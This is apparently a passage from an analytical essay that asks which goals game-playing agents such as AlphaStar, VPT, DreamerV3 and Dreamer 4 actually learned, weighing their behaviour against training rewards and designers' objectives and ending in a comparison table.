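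AlphaStar, which could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, provides a clearer example of missing skill. In smaller experiments, much tighter limits made agents weaker, but so did looser ones. A looser limit leaves every old strategy available, so an agent that learned perfectly would not get worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent more of their training refining small-scale fighting and less on learning varied strategies. Better fighting wins games, so these agents need not have had a different goal. Like OpenAI Five's heroes in their single lane, they may have learned an early improvement that kept them from finding a larger one.

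AlphaStar's strategies are better evidence that it pursued winning. Agents in the earlier version first favoured risky early attacks, then dropped them as training progressed. Some learned to sacrifice two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers. Such a sacrifice makes sense if the agent pursued victory, but not if it valued its units for their own sake.

### Agents with individual objectives

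According to DeepMind's 2019 post, each agent in the earlier version had its own learning objective, which could change during training. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, while another might have to beat a range of rivals and build more of a certain unit. DeepMind drew the agents for its matches from the most effective mixture in the league, without picking the same one twice. An agent that relied heavily on one unit may have done so because of its individual reward, but the post doesn't give the objectives of the agents that played.

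In the final version of AlphaStar, the choice of opponents had a large effect on what agents learned. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. An exploiter could earn its reward with a trick that beat certain opponents, even if the trick failed against others. Describing an agent's goal as "winning" is therefore incomplete unless the description also specifies the opponents.

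In January 2019, MaNa won an exhibition game against an AlphaStar prototype that had to move a camera and had trained for only seven days. DeepMind didn't explain what weakness he exploited, either when it reported the defeat or in the later paper, so we can't tell whether the prototype misjudged its position, lacked some other skill or pursued the wrong thing. Its rating in DeepMind's internal tests was above 7,000, well above the estimates for both professionals. The loss may have been bad luck, but agents can also earn high ratings against each other despite having weaknesses that a person can find.

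### Cloned behavior in Minecraft

VPT's cloned agent was trained only to predict what players would do, but it killed zombies at night, ate berries and mushrooms, picked flowers, made dyes from them and took rare items from village chests. A version trained further on house-building raided villages more often.

A goal such as finding food may predict what the Minecraft agent does for a few seconds, but no single goal explains its behavior around zombies, flowers and village chests. Over longer periods, the best way to predict its behavior is to ask what a human player would probably do in the same situation.

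Baker and colleagues also trained a version of the clone on about 17,000 hours of captioned video to try giving it goals in words. They gave it sentences such as "I'm going to explore" and measured its behavior over 1,000 five-minute episodes for each sentence. Sentences about exploring or finding water made it travel farther, and sentences about wood, seeds or dirt made it collect more of them. But the researchers couldn't steer it towards picking flowers or hunting, although the original clone did both without a prompt.

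When the Minecraft agent had materials for a stone pickaxe and was asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone one, as players usually do. A wooden pickaxe is no harder to craft, so the agent didn't fail for lack of crafting skill. It may have understood the request poorly, but either way, human habit influenced its choice more than the instruction did.

### What reinforcement learning kept

Reinforcement learning gave VPT's agent a clearer goal. With the KL penalty, the agent kept the clone's ability to gather wood and craft, and learned to explore caves, mine in efficient patterns and return to crafting tables it had placed earlier. An agent trained without the penalty apparently forgot skills it would have needed later. The published results track items obtained on the way to a diamond pickaxe, so they don't show whether either agent still picked flowers, fought zombies or looted villages.

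The successful agent burned wooden pickaxes as fuel once it was ready to make iron tools. It had already received the reward for making one, and burning them helped with the next step. This suggests it did not value pickaxes for their own sake.

The Minecraft agent collected coal and torches but rarely used them, which looks more like pursuing the training reward. It resembles the maze agent that collected useless keys, except that coal and torches did earn reward in training.

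The agent also rarely collected the three spare logs that the designers had rewarded, though it may have taken that reward into account. Chopping three logs takes at least nine seconds and earns 0.375 points. With VPT's discount factor, a nine-second delay lowers the value of all later rewards by about 16%. If those later rewards were worth more than about 2.3 points, the agent would do better to skip the logs.

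### After the first diamond

Once an agent has a diamond, the actions that earn training reward can differ from those that serve the designers' objective. Baker and colleagues did not limit the rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes, because they wanted their agent to continue after making its first diamond pickaxe. An agent that followed this reward would keep mining and crafting until the episode ended, while one that pursued a single diamond pickaxe would have no reason to continue after making it.

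The researchers don't describe what the agent did after finding a diamond, but its average reward suggests that it sometimes mined several. The agent averaged about 25 points per episode, and all the items before the diamond are worth at most 24. It found diamonds in fewer than one episode in five, so in those episodes it must have earned at least five points on average from diamonds and diamond pickaxes. A single diamond is worth only 2.67 points, though the estimate depends on rounded figures.

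When the agent found diamonds, it made a diamond pickaxe only about one time in eight. An agent with three diamonds could earn 8 points by crafting the pickaxe, as much as by finding three more diamonds. The training reward and the designers' objective both favoured crafting, so a different goal probably doesn't explain why the agent so often failed to craft one. It may have lacked practice, or run out of time, sticks or diamonds.

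DreamerV3 had a very different incentive. Hafner and colleagues rewarded the agent for each item only once per episode, but let the episode continue after it found a diamond until it died or 30 minutes had passed. After the diamond, only changes in health affected its reward, and only by small amounts. An agent that followed this reward would avoid injury and have no reason to look for another diamond. If it kept mining, that would suggest it had learned either to pursue diamonds themselves or just to repeat what had worked before.

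The paper does not report which of these happened. DreamerV3's input included the items it had already collected, so it had the information to change its behavior. But it rarely found diamonds, so it had very little practice at what to do after finding one.

The Minecraft agent pursued some things that earned no immediate reward, such as the extra cobblestone it needed for a furnace. Its value function had evidently learned that the extra cobblestone would lead to later rewards.

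Dreamer 4 got its goals from a list of instructions, the last of which was to mine diamonds for the rest of the episode. If it kept mining after finding its first diamond, it would just be following this instruction. The published success rates don't show how many diamonds it found in each episode.

Goals are easier to separate from knowledge in the Minecraft agent built by Hafner and colleagues than in AlphaZero. The agent's policy receives the current task as input, but the part of the network that predicts the game does not, so its predictions depend on the agent's actions and not on its goal. Reinforcement learning then changed only the policy and the value function. In principle, researchers could change the task without changing the agent's knowledge of Minecraft.

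An agent can also seem unskilled because it hasn't been told what to do. Without instructions, an agent trained by behavioral cloning on top of the world model almost never made an iron pickaxe, but it made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of episodes, so it may have lacked a goal more than ability.

| Agent | Evidence | Best-supported description of its goal | Rival description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Lost only 42 of 7,257 public games, but a change to 128 parameters raised its win rate without raising its reward | Gaining the advantages that its training rewarded, including victory | Winning, with some gaps in skill |
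| AlphaStar | Sacrificed units to hurt the opponent, but seemed not to use abilities that people lack | Winning with strategies and controls close to human ones | Winning by any means, without having discovered better controls |
| VPT, cloned only | Fought zombies, made dyes and looted villages; often followed habit instead of instructions | No lasting goal; doing what a player would probably do next | A series of short-lived goals copied from people |
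| VPT after reinforcement learning | Collected coal and torches but rarely used them; probably mined several diamonds in some episodes | Obtaining the items that its training rewarded | Making a diamond pickaxe, with too little skill at the last step |
| DreamerV3 | Gathered extra materials for later items; no report of its behavior after a diamond | Obtaining each of the 12 items once | Finding diamonds, even after the first |
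| Dreamer 4 | Followed a fixed list of tasks; similar cloned agents did far worse without instructions | Completing the current instruction | Imitating what people do when they are about to complete that task |
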